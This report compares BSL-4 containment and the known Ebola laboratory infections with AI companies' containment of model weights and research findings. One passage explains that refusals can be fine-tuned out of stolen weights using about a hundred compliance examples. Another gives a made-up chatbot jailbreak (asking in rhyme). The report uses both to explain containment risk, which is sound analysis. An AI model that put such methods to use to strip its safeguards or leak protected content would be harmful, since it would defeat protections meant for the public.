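# Ebola laboratory infections and the containment of AI model weights and dangerous research

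## What do biosafety levels contain, and what would AI companies have to contain?

Biosafety is the set of precautions that keep laboratory workers from catching the pathogens they study and keep those pathogens inside the building. Work on Ebola virus requires the strictest of these precautions and is done by people with long training who know what the virus does to the human body. Some of them have still infected themselves by puncturing a glove with a needle, and some have died. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also need to contain the files that make up their most capable models, and research findings that could help someone do serious harm. The Ebola infections are a reason to ask how reliable that containment can be.

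Much depends on what the suits, filters and airlocks of such a laboratory can stop, and on what gets past them.

### The four levels

The American reference work on biosafety is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes jointly with the main federal funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The first edition came out in 1984 and the sixth in 2020. Its editors call it advisory and say they do not intend it as a regulation, but for Ebola virus, federal inspectors use a checklist that cites the manual alongside the law.

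The manual has four biosafety levels (BSL), and each adds precautions to those of the level below. At BSL-1, people work on an open bench in a room with a sink, and wear a coat and gloves as needed. The organisms at this level, such as baker's yeast, do not cause disease in healthy adults, according to Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms*. *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, belongs at BSL-2. Laboratories at this level restrict access during work, and people use a safety cabinet for any procedure that could create splashes or an aerosol (a mist fine enough to inhale), according to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*.

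BSL-3 is for agents that can cause lethal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. At this level, the room itself helps contain the agent. A North Dakota State University chart, based on the manual's previous edition, lists self-closing double doors, air that flows into the laboratory, and no recirculation of exhaust. BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that often kill and for which few vaccines or treatments exist. The trade magazine Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?* gives Ebola, Marburg and Lassa viruses as examples. Ebola virus has stayed at this level even though a vaccine and two antibody treatments now exist for its deadliest species.

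### Through a BSL-4 suit laboratory

WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020) describes two ways to build a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. In a cabinet laboratory, the virus stays inside a line of airtight cabinets, and the worker reaches in through heavy rubber gloves mounted in the front. In a suit laboratory, the worker enters the room where the virus is handled, wearing a suit that takes the place of the cabinet wall.

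A worker entering a suit laboratory first takes off all personal clothing and puts on scrubs. The worker then puts on a one-piece suit that covers the whole body and has been inspected for holes, especially in the gloves. A hose supplies the suit with filtered air and keeps the pressure inside higher than in the room, which protects the worker because a small tear blows air out instead of letting room air in. The worker enters the laboratory through an airlock with airtight doors. The laboratory has lower pressure than the spaces around it, which protects everybody else because any leak in the walls or doors draws air inwards.

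Inside, the worker plugs the suit into an air line and handles the virus in a biological safety cabinet, an open-fronted box with a fan that draws air in past the worker's arms and out through a filter. CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* prohibits work with open vessels on the open bench. It also requires exhaust air to pass through two high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters in a row before it goes outdoors, so that the second still filters the air if the first fails. Under WHO's rules, nobody may work alone, and the laboratory must have a way to watch and record what people do inside.

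Leaving the laboratory takes longer than entering it. A chemical shower disinfects the outside of the suit. The worker then removes the suit and scrubs in a "dirty" changing room, takes an ordinary shower, and dresses in a "clean" changing room. Water from the showers and the laboratory is treated with heat or chemicals before it reaches the drains, and solid waste must also be free of live pathogens before it leaves. These procedures slow research. At the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, an NIH laboratory in Maryland, staff expected an experiment to take twice as long as it would at BSL-2. The facility also required new workers to make at least 40 supervised visits and spend 100 hours inside before they worked independently.

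Specialists sort these barriers by what they enclose. Primary containment is the barrier closest to the pathogen. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US health department's preparedness office, gives safety cabinets and sealed centrifuges as examples. The positive-pressure suit is also a primary barrier, but it encloses the worker. Secondary containment is the surrounding room and building, including the airlock, inward airflow, exhaust filters and waste treatment. Some experiments use animals too large for any cabinet, and WHO notes that the laboratory itself then has to serve as the primary containment. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* counts practices and procedures as containment too.

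Nearly all of the equipment acts on air, water and surfaces. Air pressure doesn't stop a needle, and neither shower reaches virus that is already under the skin. A worker infected by a needle can follow the exit procedure and still carry the virus out through every barrier without setting off an alarm.

### Exposure, infection and escape

This section distinguishes three events. An exposure is contact with a pathogen that could cause infection, whether or not it does. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through work in a laboratory. An escape is the unintended movement of a pathogen out of a laboratory, including when an infected worker carries it out.

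A researcher who pricks her finger with a needle that has held Ebola virus has had an exposure. She will know within about three weeks whether she is also infected, since that is the longest the virus normally takes to cause symptoms. If she reports the accident at once and spends those weeks in an isolation unit, she may fall gravely ill without the virus ever reaching the outside world. If she is infected, tells nobody and goes home, that is an escape, even if she never passes the virus on. How likely an escape is to become an outbreak depends on the pathogen and on how quickly anyone notices.

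A count of exposures is therefore a poor guide to the number of infections, and an even worse one to the number of escapes. People who argue about laboratory safety sometimes confuse the three, treating a long list of needle pricks as a list of narrowly avoided epidemics, or the absence of an epidemic as evidence that nothing went wrong. American rules may soon distinguish them more clearly. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would require institutions to report confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infections and any loss of containment that could put the community at risk. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, they would have to report every incident, including potential exposures.

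### From fixed levels to risk assessment

The risk of laboratory work depends on the pathogen, what someone is doing with it, and how competent that person is. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO's earlier manuals sorted pathogens into risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels, and WHO concluded that this had encouraged readers to choose the level from the risk group alone.

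The fourth edition therefore starts from the procedure. A laboratory works out how an exposure or release could happen during a particular piece of work, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. It then chooses its precautions or decides that the work should not go ahead. The precautions come in three bands: core requirements for nearly everything, heightened control measures for riskier work, and maximum containment measures, which correspond to the old BSL-4. The same virus can require different precautions for different procedures. People ran rapid tests for COVID-19 outside laboratories, while growing live virus from a sample called for heightened controls, as WHO (2021) pointed out when it announced the manual.

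The United States still uses the four levels, but the two approaches differ less than their labels suggest. CDC and NIH also make risk assessment the core principle of their manual, and Lab Manager, in a September 2026 update, describes a biosafety level as "the conclusion of a risk assessment". In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether risk groups were still useful as a starting point, compared with biosafety levels.

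Fixed levels are still easier to inspect. An inspector can check for two filters and a chemical shower, but it is much harder to check a judgement about how much protection is needed, particularly when the people who made it want to get on with the experiment. An AI company that decides for itself how much protection its work needs is in a similar position, and it has a commercial reason to proceed.

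### Model weights

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The trained model answers a question by turning the words into numbers and combining them with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and much of the know-how for writing one is public. Most of what a company pays for in training is in the weights, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

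The size of a model's weight file is the number of weights times the space each one takes up. GPT-2, a text generator that the American company OpenAI published in full in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 3 gigabytes, about as much as a film. GPT-2 is far too weak to do much harm. Leading American companies do not usually disclose the size of their current models, but some open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, have a trillion weights or more. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and sending it out of the building over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours.

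Running such a model is harder than carrying it, because the weights have to be held in the memory of specialised chips, but a small organisation could still do it. Rounding each weight to half a byte makes the model somewhat worse but shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Cloud companies rent out such servers by the hour.

When a company offers its model over the internet, the weights stay on its own machines and customers see only the answers. The company can keep logs, close accounts, and use a second model to screen for dangerous requests. Someone who has a copy of the weights faces none of these safeguards. The copy still has the model's training to refuse certain requests, but refusal is only a pattern in the weights, and the holder can remove it with the same method that the company used to instill it. The holder collects examples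 of an assistant complying with forbidden requests and adjusts the weights until the model does the same. With some open-weight models, a hundred or so examples have been enough to remove most refusals, compared with the trillions of words used in the original training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because the holder then has to find the material and teach it to the model, though a capable model may still work some of it out.

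Model weights can get out through accidental disclosure, in which an insider makes a mistake, or through weight theft, in which someone who is not entitled to the weights deliberately copies them. Biologists make a similar distinction. WHO uses "biosafety" for preventing unintentional exposure and release, and "biosecurity" for protecting against theft, misuse and unauthorised access. The security levels that the research institute RAND drew up for model weights, SL1 to SL5, grade a developer by how capable an attacker it could withstand, so they correspond mostly to biosecurity. Because the Ebola infections were accidents, they are most relevant to accidental disclosure and are weak evidence about weight theft.

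The terms "exposure" and "escape" apply only partly to AI companies. If an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the public for an afternoon and nobody outside finds it, this is a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not. It resembles an exposure without an infection. If even one stranger downloads a file from the folder, the file has already escaped, and the company has no equivalent of Ebola's incubation period, which can last three weeks, in which to act.

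### Dangerous research results

AI companies would also have to contain dangerous research results, meaning findings, methods or datasets that would help someone cause serious harm if they spread. Biologists have dealt with this problem for decades. They call it "dual use", a term WHO applies to materials, information and technologies that are meant for benefit but could be misused to cause harm. In AI, some of these results come from safety work. To test whether a model could help a person build a weapon, testers need a set of questions and the correct answers. They also check whether the model's refusals hold by looking for ways around them, and sometimes they find one.

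A discovery that an AI company needs to contain may fit in a single sentence. As a harmless example, a restaurant chain might instruct its chatbot never to give away the recipe for the house sauce, and a tester might discover that it does so whenever the customer asks in rhyme. Using this discovery takes no stolen file or rented server, and if the tester mentions it to a friend over lunch, the friend can use it too. The company can lock up the written report, but the tester will still remember the discovery after leaving work.

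Such results stay dangerous for very different lengths of time. The restaurant chain can repair its chatbot, after which the rhyme trick is of little use. A trick that works on a set of model weights keeps working on every copy outside the developer's control, because the developer can't repair those copies. A finding about how to make a pathogen more dangerous also stays dangerous, whatever software updates are made.

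## What happened in the Ebola laboratory infections?

Three people are known to have caught Ebola virus by working with it in a laboratory. A researcher at Porton Down in England fell ill in 1976 and recovered. Two Russian workers died, one in 1996 and the other in 2004. Accidents in the United States, Germany and Hungary exposed three more people, but none had a proven infection. Some lists also include a scientist who caught a related virus in 1994 during an autopsy on a chimpanzee, although the autopsy took place in the field, not in a laboratory.

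There may have been other cases. Both Russian deaths happened at institutes that once belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Bangor Daily News reports that at least four Russian military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders since the Cold War. Accidents that cause no illness also get much less attention than deaths.

| Case | Task | Accident | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
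| Porton Down, England, November 1976 | Injecting guinea pigs | Needle touched left thumb | Hospital on day 6; interferon and survivors' plasma | Infected, recovered; no spread |
| Sergiev Posad, Russia, 1996 | Developing a treatment from horse serum | Cut through gloves | None until she was ill; she reportedly hid the cut | Infected, died; no known spread |
| Vector, Russia, May 2004 | Drawing blood from a guinea pig | Needle through two layers of gloves | Hospital at once | Infected, died after two weeks; no known spread |
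| Fort Detrick, United States, February 2004 | Injecting mice | Mouse kicked the syringe; needle through gloves | Wound washed at once; 21 days' isolation | Not infected |
| Hamburg, Germany, March 2009 | Injecting mice | Needle through the side of its cap and three gloves | Isolation; experimental vaccine within two days | No infection detected |
| Hungary, 2018 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No proven infection |
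| Côte d'Ivoire, 1994 (borderline) | Chimpanzee autopsy in the field | Contact with the infected animal | Unclear | Infected with Taï Forest virus, survived; no spread |

### Porton Down, 1976

In the second half of 1976, an unknown fever killed people in southern Sudan and in northern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Zaire, 280 of the 318 people with recorded cases died. Laboratories in Belgium, the United States and England received specimens from patients, and by mid-October all three had seen a virus that looked like Marburg virus under the electron microscope but was distinct from it. The English laboratory was the Microbiological Research Establishment at Porton Down, near Salisbury.

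*Ebola* (Vella, 1995) gives the fullest description of the accident there. Vella had helped to find treatments for the patient and was writing nearly twenty years later. A senior scientific officer was injecting guinea pigs with the new virus when his hand wavered and the needle lightly touched his left thumb.

Six days later he had a headache, abdominal pain and a temperature of 37.4°C, and he entered an isolation hospital in London. The staff nursed him inside a plastic isolator which, like a BSL-4 laboratory, had lower pressure than its surroundings. They gave him interferon, a protein with a general antiviral effect, twice a day for two weeks. On the eighth day his temperature reached 39°C and he had a rash. He received 450 millilitres of plasma from people who had survived the disease in Zaire, in the hope that their antibodies would help, and later another 380 millilitres from Sudan.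 Between the tenth and twelfth days he vomited persistently and was extremely weak and mentally disturbed. He began to improve on the thirteenth day and took ten weeks to convalesce. Vella put the cost of his care at a quarter of a million pounds.

Emond, Evans and colleagues, who published the case in the *British Medical Journal*, call the illness mild. It was mild only compared with the illness of patients in Africa, most of whom had died by that stage. Emond and colleagues suggest that the interferon and plasma may have helped, but one case was not enough to tell. The patient kept excreting small amounts of virus for some weeks.

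Accounts of the accident disagree on its date. Vella gives 15 November, other accounts give 5 November, and Emond and colleagues' summary gives only the month. The discrepancy does not affect Vella's timeline of the illness, which counts days from the accident.

The accounts also disagree about what was in the syringe. Emond and colleagues write that the investigator was processing material from patients in Africa, and *Epidemiology of Ebolaviruses from an Etiological Perspective* (Jain, Khaiboullina and colleagues, 2023) repeats this. According to Vella, the syringe held material prepared from the liver of an infected guinea pig. Both could be true if the guinea pig had been infected with virus from a patient, which would be an ordinary way to study a new virus. Vella's version is more specific, and if it is right, the Porton Down accident happened during animal research, like the later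 ones.

### Two deaths in Russia

Nadezhda Makovetskaya was a technician at a military microbiology institute in Sergiev Posad, near Moscow. In 1996 the institute was developing an Ebola treatment from horse blood serum. According to the Bangor Daily News, she cut herself through her gloves despite wearing several layers of protective clothing, and told no one because she feared getting into trouble. By the time she went to a doctor, it was too late to help her. According to one account, she was buried in a sack of powdered bleach.

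Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who oversaw biodefence work at the defence ministry, told Russian journalists that the size of the horses made the job unusually risky and that Makovetskaya had hidden the accident from her superiors. The other account of her silence comes from a former weapons scientist who had been one of her overseers. Both men may well be right, but they belonged to the system that had put her in danger, and a concealed accident reflects less badly on an institute than one it knew about and handled poorly. The explanation that she feared punishment is even harder to check, because there is no known account from Makovetskaya herself.

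If she had reported the cut, she might still have died, because no treatment had good evidence behind it in 1996. But reporting it would certainly have reduced the risk to other people, because doctors could have isolated her before she had symptoms, and anyone caring for her would have known that she might have Ebola.

Antonina Presnyakova was 46 and worked at Vector, a state virology centre outside Novosibirsk in Siberia. In May 2004 she was drawing blood from an infected guinea pig when the needle went through two layers of gloves and into her left hand. *Russian scientist dies of Ebola after lab accident* (2004), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, includes a Reuters report that "her hand just slipped". CIDRAP dates the accident to 5 May and Bangor Daily News to 4 May. She was hospitalised immediately in a special unit on Vector's grounds and died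 on 19 May.

Presnyakova therefore got the prompt care that Makovetskaya had missed, but she still died. Vector observed the people who had treated her or investigated the accident for 21 days, examining them daily and taking their temperatures twice a day.

Accounts differ on when Vector informed WHO. The New York Times reported that Vector had waited about two weeks, so advice from WHO's experts was not available at the start. Vector's spokeswoman, Natalya Skultetskaya, denied this in The Moscow Times' *Scientist Dies in Lab Accident*. She said that the centre had told both WHO and the Russian health ministry immediately, and that on WHO's advice it had held a conference call with a doctor who had treated Ebola patients in Africa.

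If the call took place while Presnyakova was alive, WHO knew about the accident before her death. Neither report gives a date, so the call could have been on the first day or the thirteenth. It is also unclear whether earlier advice would have saved her. Three months before, American specialists had consulted experts around the world about a similar accident at Fort Detrick and had found no proven treatment.

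### A kicked syringe at Fort Detrick

The Fort Detrick accident happened at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID). *Managing Potential Laboratory Exposure to Ebola Virus* (Kortepeter, Martin and colleagues, 2008) describes it in much more detail than anyone has published about the Russian cases.

In February 2004 a virologist was working in a BSL-4 suit laboratory with mice that had been infected two days earlier with a mouse-adapted strain of Ebola virus. Nobody knew how dangerous the strain was to people. The virologist was following the standard procedure, which was to hold each mouse and inject antibodies into its abdomen, using the same syringe for one mouse after another. The fifth mouse kicked the syringe, and the needle went through the gloves on the virologist's left hand and made a small cut.

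The virologist immediately squeezed the wound to make it bleed, went through the chemical shower, rinsed the cut with a litre of sterile water, and scrubbed it with iodine disinfectant for ten minutes. There was reason to think any dose was small, because the mice had no signs of illness yet and the gloves might have wiped some of the virus off the needle as it passed through.

USAMRIID considered sending the virologist home with regular check-ups, as it had done after some less serious exposures. It decided against this because a needle through the skin transmits Ebola virus efficiently, and patients infected that way are more likely to die. The virologist agreed to go into isolation on the base, where doctors tested for the virus every day. The doctors got emergency permission to use two experimental drugs, which they planned to give only if they found evidence of infection.

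Neither drug was needed. The virologist stayed well, produced no antibodies to the virus, and left after 21 days. Tests did not confirm virus in the blood of any of the five mice at the time of the accident, so the needle may not have carried the virus. The case is therefore weak evidence that washing a wound prevents infection, although washing it was sensible.

### The isolation suite and its 21 admissions

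The virologist spent those three weeks in USAMRIID's medical containment suite, which people there called "the slammer" because its doors had airtight gaskets. The suite had two patient rooms and a treatment room, and covered 1,288 square feet. It was in effect a small hospital ward built like a BSL-4 laboratory, and staff could wear the laboratory workers' suits if a patient became ill.

Kortepeter and colleagues list 21 people whom USAMRIID admitted, or considered candidates for admission, between 1972 and 2004. Eighteen were its own investigators. Nine of the 21 had pricked or cut a finger, four had been near a vial that leaked or broke open, and three had been wearing a protective suit with a failed seam or a defective seal. The rest had been exposed in the field, through waste, or in unspecified ways. Isolation lasted between three days and six weeks. Some people stayed in improvised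 or more conventional rooms rather than the suite, in one case because the suite was closed for maintenance.

None of the 21 fell ill or developed antibodies. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about Ebola than it seems, because only two of the entries involve Ebola virus (the 2004 accident and a field exposure in 1981 recorded as "Ebola/Lassa"). Most of the others involve Lassa, Machupo or Junin virus, which also cause haemorrhagic fevers, and four people had been exposed to viruses for which they would probably not be admitted to the suite today. Eight people also received plasma from survivors, and some of them might otherwise have become ill.

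The numbers are also small. Kortepeter and colleagues count 14 admissions after excluding the low-risk and improvised cases and the less dangerous viruses. Eight of these were for a needle or other sharp object breaking the skin. If each injury had carried a 31% chance of infection, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no infections, so the record is compatible with a sharps injury being quite dangerous.

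The list also cannot be used to count all the accidents at USAMRIID. From 1985 to 2003, the institute considered no exposure in its BSL-4 laboratories serious enough for quarantine. For some lesser exposures, it checked people's temperature twice a day and kept them out of the laboratory, and these exposures do not appear in the table of admissions.

### Hamburg, 2009

On 12 March 2009 a 45-year-old virologist at the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine in Hamburg pricked her finger with a needle just after injecting a mouse in the BSL-4 laboratory. *Management of accidental exposure to Ebola virus* (Günther, Feldmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that the syringe contained Ebola virus of the Zaire species, the deadliest, mixed with an oily substance that strengthens an immune response. The Romanian medical magazine Revista Galenus, which summarised the case report, adds that the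 virus had been concentrated in a centrifuge. This needle is the most likely of those in these accidents to have carried a large dose.

The virologist was recapping a needle when the point came out through the side of the cap and went through all three of her gloves, leaving a visible puncture that did not bleed. Scientific American's *Frightening brush with Ebola* reports that she was injecting mice at the time, but the account in Revista Galenus is more precise and comes from the case report.

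She reported the accident and went to hospital. Her quarantine began on the Friday, the day after the accident, according to The Local's *Hamburg scientist quarantined after contact with Ebola virus* (2009). On the evening of the accident, her colleagues spoke by phone with American and Canadian scientists about an experimental vaccine. It had protected some monkeys even when given after infection, but no person had ever received it. They decided to offer it to her, and a laboratory in Winnipeg sent a dose. She received it 48 hours after the accident, according to Günther and colleagues; *Postexposure Treatment of Marburg Virus Infection*, a study of a similar vaccine in monkeys, puts the interval at about 40 hours.

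Twelve hours after the injection she developed a fever. Fever can be an early symptom of Ebola or a reaction to a vaccine, and for a while her doctors could not tell which it was. The vaccine also complicated the blood tests. It was a live, weakened virus of a different kind carrying the gene for Ebola virus's surface protein, so finding that gene in her blood could not show whether she had Ebola. Doctors had to look for other parts of the Ebola genome. They found none during three weeks of observation, and she went home healthy.

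It is impossible to know whether the vaccine stopped an infection or the Hamburg virologist was never infected. Stephan Günther, who headed the institute's virology department, gave Scientific American both explanations at the time, and the monkey study doesn't settle the question. The Hamburg case is therefore an exposure, and lists that count it as a laboratory-acquired infection are wrong. CDC's *Outbreak History* (2024) includes both Russian deaths but has no entry for Hamburg. Loose wording makes the error easy to make. Bangor Daily News, for example, describes "similar exposures" in the United States, Germany and Britain whose victims survived. This groups the virologists at Fort Detrick and Hamburg, who never had Ebola as far as anyone could tell, with the man at Porton Down, who did.

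A laboratory worker today would have better protection, because a vaccine of the same design received its American licence in December 2019. In *Use of Ebola Vaccine*, Choi, Cossaboom and colleagues (2021) set out the official recommendation that staff at American BSL-4 facilities receive it before any exposure. They estimate that about 400 people work at the eight facilities that handle live Ebola virus. In a trial during the West African epidemic, among the 2,108 people vaccinated immediately, none developed the disease ten or more days later, compared with 10 of the 1,429 people whose vaccination was delayed by three weeks. But those people were at risk from contact with patients, and the trial did not test whether the vaccine protects someone when a needle puts concentrated virus under the skin.

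### Hungary and Côte d'Ivoire

The 2018 exposure in Hungary did not lead to a proven infection. Few details of the task, the accident or the response are public, so the case adds little to the others.

The 1994 infection is better known but harder to classify. A scientist performed an autopsy on a dead chimpanzee in Côte d'Ivoire and caught a new species of ebolavirus, now called Taï Forest virus. The scientist survived, and Jain and colleagues report that nobody else is known to have caught this species since. Kortepeter and colleagues list the infection alongside the one at Porton Down as laboratory-acquired. The scientist did catch the virus through scientific work, but it was already in the forest and there was no laboratory containment to fail, so the infection belongs with accidents in field research.

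### Nobody else caught the virus

The laboratory infections were failures to protect workers, but none of these people is known to have infected anyone else. Emond and colleagues report no spread to hospital staff or the community in 1976, and Vella also records no secondary cases. CDC counts each of the Russian accidents as one case and one death.

At Porton Down the virus did get out of the building, though. The researcher was admitted to hospital on the sixth day, and the authorities then quarantined his family and colleagues at home because they had been in contact with him. Strictly speaking, this was an escape, although he infected no one else. The same is probably true of Makovetskaya, if she went home between cutting herself and falling ill.

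The infection went no further partly because of how Ebola spreads. People with Ebola cannot pass it on before they have symptoms, as Choi and colleagues explain, and after that it spreads through direct contact with body fluids or contaminated objects. A laboratory that knows about a needle prick therefore has at least a couple of days, and usually more, to isolate the worker. If the virus had spread through the air before symptoms appeared, the Porton Down researcher could have infected his family and colleagues during the six days he spent among them.

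### Sharp instruments, animals and luck

All five well-documented laboratory accidents involved a needle or a cut and happened during work with animals or material from them. Animal research on Ebola requires many injections and blood samples, and each one brings a sharp point close to the hand holding the animal. But a moving animal was the direct cause only at Fort Detrick. At Porton Down and Vector the worker's own hand moved, and in Hamburg the accident happened after the injection.

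Extra gloves did not prevent any of these injuries. Presnyakova was wearing two layers and the Hamburg virologist three. Kortepeter and colleagues suggest that gloves may still reduce the dose by wiping the needle. Protection against contaminated air seems to have worked better. Even the three people at USAMRIID whose suits had failed seams or seals did not become infected.

Three of the five accidents led to infection, but the risk per accident can't be taken as 60%, because an Ebola death makes the news while a needle prick that causes no illness may never be reported outside the laboratory. How well people responded doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. Presnyakova died even though she went to hospital at once. The Porton Down researcher became seriously ill but survived. The Hamburg virologist had been handling concentrated virus but stayed healthy, and nobody has established why.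 The virologist at Fort Detrick may have avoided infection because the needle had no virus on it.

Prompt reporting could not guarantee survival in 2004, but it is more useful now that there are treatments. Choi and colleagues report that in a trial of Ebola drugs in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the odds of death rose by 11% for each day that a patient had symptoms before joining. Those patients were in an outbreak, whereas a laboratory worker who reports a needle prick can be under observation before the first symptom. Makovetskaya, who is said to have hidden a needle prick, did not have these treatments, but a worker who hid one today would be giving them up.

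## How often does a laboratory accident become an escape?

Most laboratory accidents infect nobody, and most laboratory infections do not spread beyond the person first infected. The Ebola cases fit that pattern, but there are too few of them to show how often accidents cause infections or outbreaks. The much larger records for other pathogens give usable estimates of how often exposure leads to infection, and weaker estimates of how often an infection starts an outbreak.

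### From exposure to infection

The best count of exposures comes from the United States, where laboratories must report every theft, loss or release of a "select agent". The several dozen select agents, which include Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, are pathogens and toxins that the government regards as a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by CDC and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), publishes yearly totals. Its definition of a release covers any occupational exposure and any movement of the agent past the primary barriers. A needle prick or a spill outside a safety cabinet counts as a release even if nothing leaves the room, so most releases are exposures rather than escapes.

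In 2024 laboratories reported 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. The program agreed that 42 carried little or no risk, and the other 231 had exposed someone. After 224 of those 231, employers gave medical checks or preventive treatment to a total of 945 people.

Few of the 945 were doing research on dangerous pathogens. All but 69 worked at institutions not registered to keep select agents. These are mostly hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later what was in it.

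Figures for earlier years are similar. Cossins's *Dude, Where's My SARS?* gives the CDC's totals for 2004 to 2010, USDA (2022) gives those for 2020, and the Federal Select Agent Program gives those for 2023.

| Period | Releases reported | Workers infected or ill | Known spread to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 | None |
| 2020 | 158 | 1 | None |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 | None |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 | None |

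About 1.7% of the reports from 2004 to 2010 involved an infection, compared with 0.3% in the three later years combined. The work may have become safer, but the number of reports also tripled, from about 90 a year to 273, and reporting more minor spills lowers the percentage without preventing any infections. Infections per worker are a better measure. About 10,000 people a year worked in these laboratories in the earlier period, so there was roughly one infection for every 6,400 years of work.

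None of these infections spread, but the record is a poor guide to what would happen after an infection with influenza or SARS. Ten of the 11 early infections were bacterial and one was fungal, and most of the bacteria on the list rarely pass from one person to another.

The program also reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since it began in 2003. This is true only because the rules exempt some weakened strains. Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 after working with an exempt strain of plague bacteria.

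All these counts depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. CDC worried that laboratories that had reported nothing for several years might be underreporting, and might be riskier than those that reported regularly. It asked the health department's inspector general to look into this, which led to HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018).

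### Two reviews of published infections

Reviews of published cases cover more countries and more kinds of laboratory. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched a database of medical papers and three collections of biosafety reports, and included articles in English, Chinese and German. They left out exposures that had infected nobody. They found 164 reports, of which 94 described infections in enough detail to use. These 94 covered 309 infections with 51 pathogens, and eight deaths.

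Only three of the 309 infections in the review involved a pathogen from the highest risk group, which includes Ebola. Half of the 309 people had caught one type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those infections belonged to a single outbreak among students and staff at American teaching and clinical laboratories. Canadian data are similar. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine accidents that led to infection, six of them with *Salmonella* or *E. coli*.

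Eight of the infections, or 2.6%, were fatal, but the death rate varied widely by pathogen. Meningococcus, a cause of meningitis, killed three of the seven people who caught it, and plague killed both people who caught it. The most common type of *Salmonella* killed one of the 154 people it infected.

The review includes only published infections. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309, surely more because of how infections are reported there than because its laboratories are careless. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the infections, so a few more like them could have changed the total a great deal. Blacksell and colleagues warn that they may have found only a small fraction of infections, and that severe cases are more likely to be published. If so, the review undercounts infections and overstates the death rate. It is also impossible to tell whether some infections happened at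 work, because a laboratory worker who catches tuberculosis or COVID-19 while it is common in the city may have caught it elsewhere.

Blacksell and colleagues also list 16 escapes, although they define the word more broadly than this report does. In four of the 16, the pathogen got past a safety cabinet or similar barrier but stayed within the laboratory, which leaves 12 releases into the outside world. Of all 16, five led to human infections, six led to none, and two infected only animals. The review gives no case numbers for the other three.

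By far the largest of the escapes happened in 2019 at a factory in Lanzhou, China, that was making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that can cause long-lasting fever in people. The factory used expired disinfectant, live bacteria got out, and 10,528 people became infected. Brucellosis hardly ever spreads between people, so nearly all of them must have caught it directly from the factory's release. An escape can therefore be very large even if no worker is infected and the disease doesn't spread from person to person.

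Dividing the 16 escapes by the 309 infections does not show that 5% of infections lead to an escape, because many of the escapes did not start with an infected worker. They included parcels of live anthrax that the senders believed to be dead, and a leaking drain that carried foot-and-mouth disease virus to nearby farms. Also, many of the 309 infected people presumably went home before anyone knew what they had, which counts as an escape in the sense used here. The *Salmonella* outbreak included children who lived with someone from a laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge that these cases technically qualified as escapes, but did not separate them from the others.

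A later review by some of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covers 2000 to 2024 and counts 712 infections in 250 reports. That is more than twice the earlier total, although the review covers only about three more years. Research laboratories had 276 of the infections, with eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227, with five deaths. The other 209 presumably come from teaching laboratories, vaccine factories and places that the reports did not specify. New accidents may explain part of the increase, but a wider search probably explains most of it, which suggests that the earlier total was well below the true number. The later total is probably too low as well, since Dhawan and colleagues describe most causes of laboratory infections as unknown or under-reported.

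*Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest series. Of its 1,126 incidents, 148 (13%) led to an outbreak, defined as five or more cases. The share among all accidents is probably lower, because accidents that harm nobody are seldom published. An outbreak by this definition also doesn't require transmission between people, since one spill in a classroom can infect five students. Deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on the work and the setting. Laboratories with stricter containment had fewer deaths and fewer outbreaks.

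### Infections that nobody noticed in time

In the best-known cases of spread from a laboratory, the people involved did not know anyone had been in danger until someone became ill.

In 1967, laboratory workers in Marburg and Frankfurt, in West Germany, and in Belgrade, in Yugoslavia, fell ill with a haemorrhagic fever. According to CDC, 31 people fell ill, including medical staff and relatives who had cared for patients, and seven died. The first to fall ill had been in contact with African green monkeys or their tissues. The virus, now called Marburg virus, was unknown at the time, so none of the laboratories was studying it.

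Smallpox escaped from British laboratories twice in the 1970s. In March 1973 an assistant at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine fell ill after watching a colleague work with the virus on an open bench. Doctors did not suspect smallpox, so they put her on a general ward. She survived, but two people visiting the patient in the next bed caught the disease and died.

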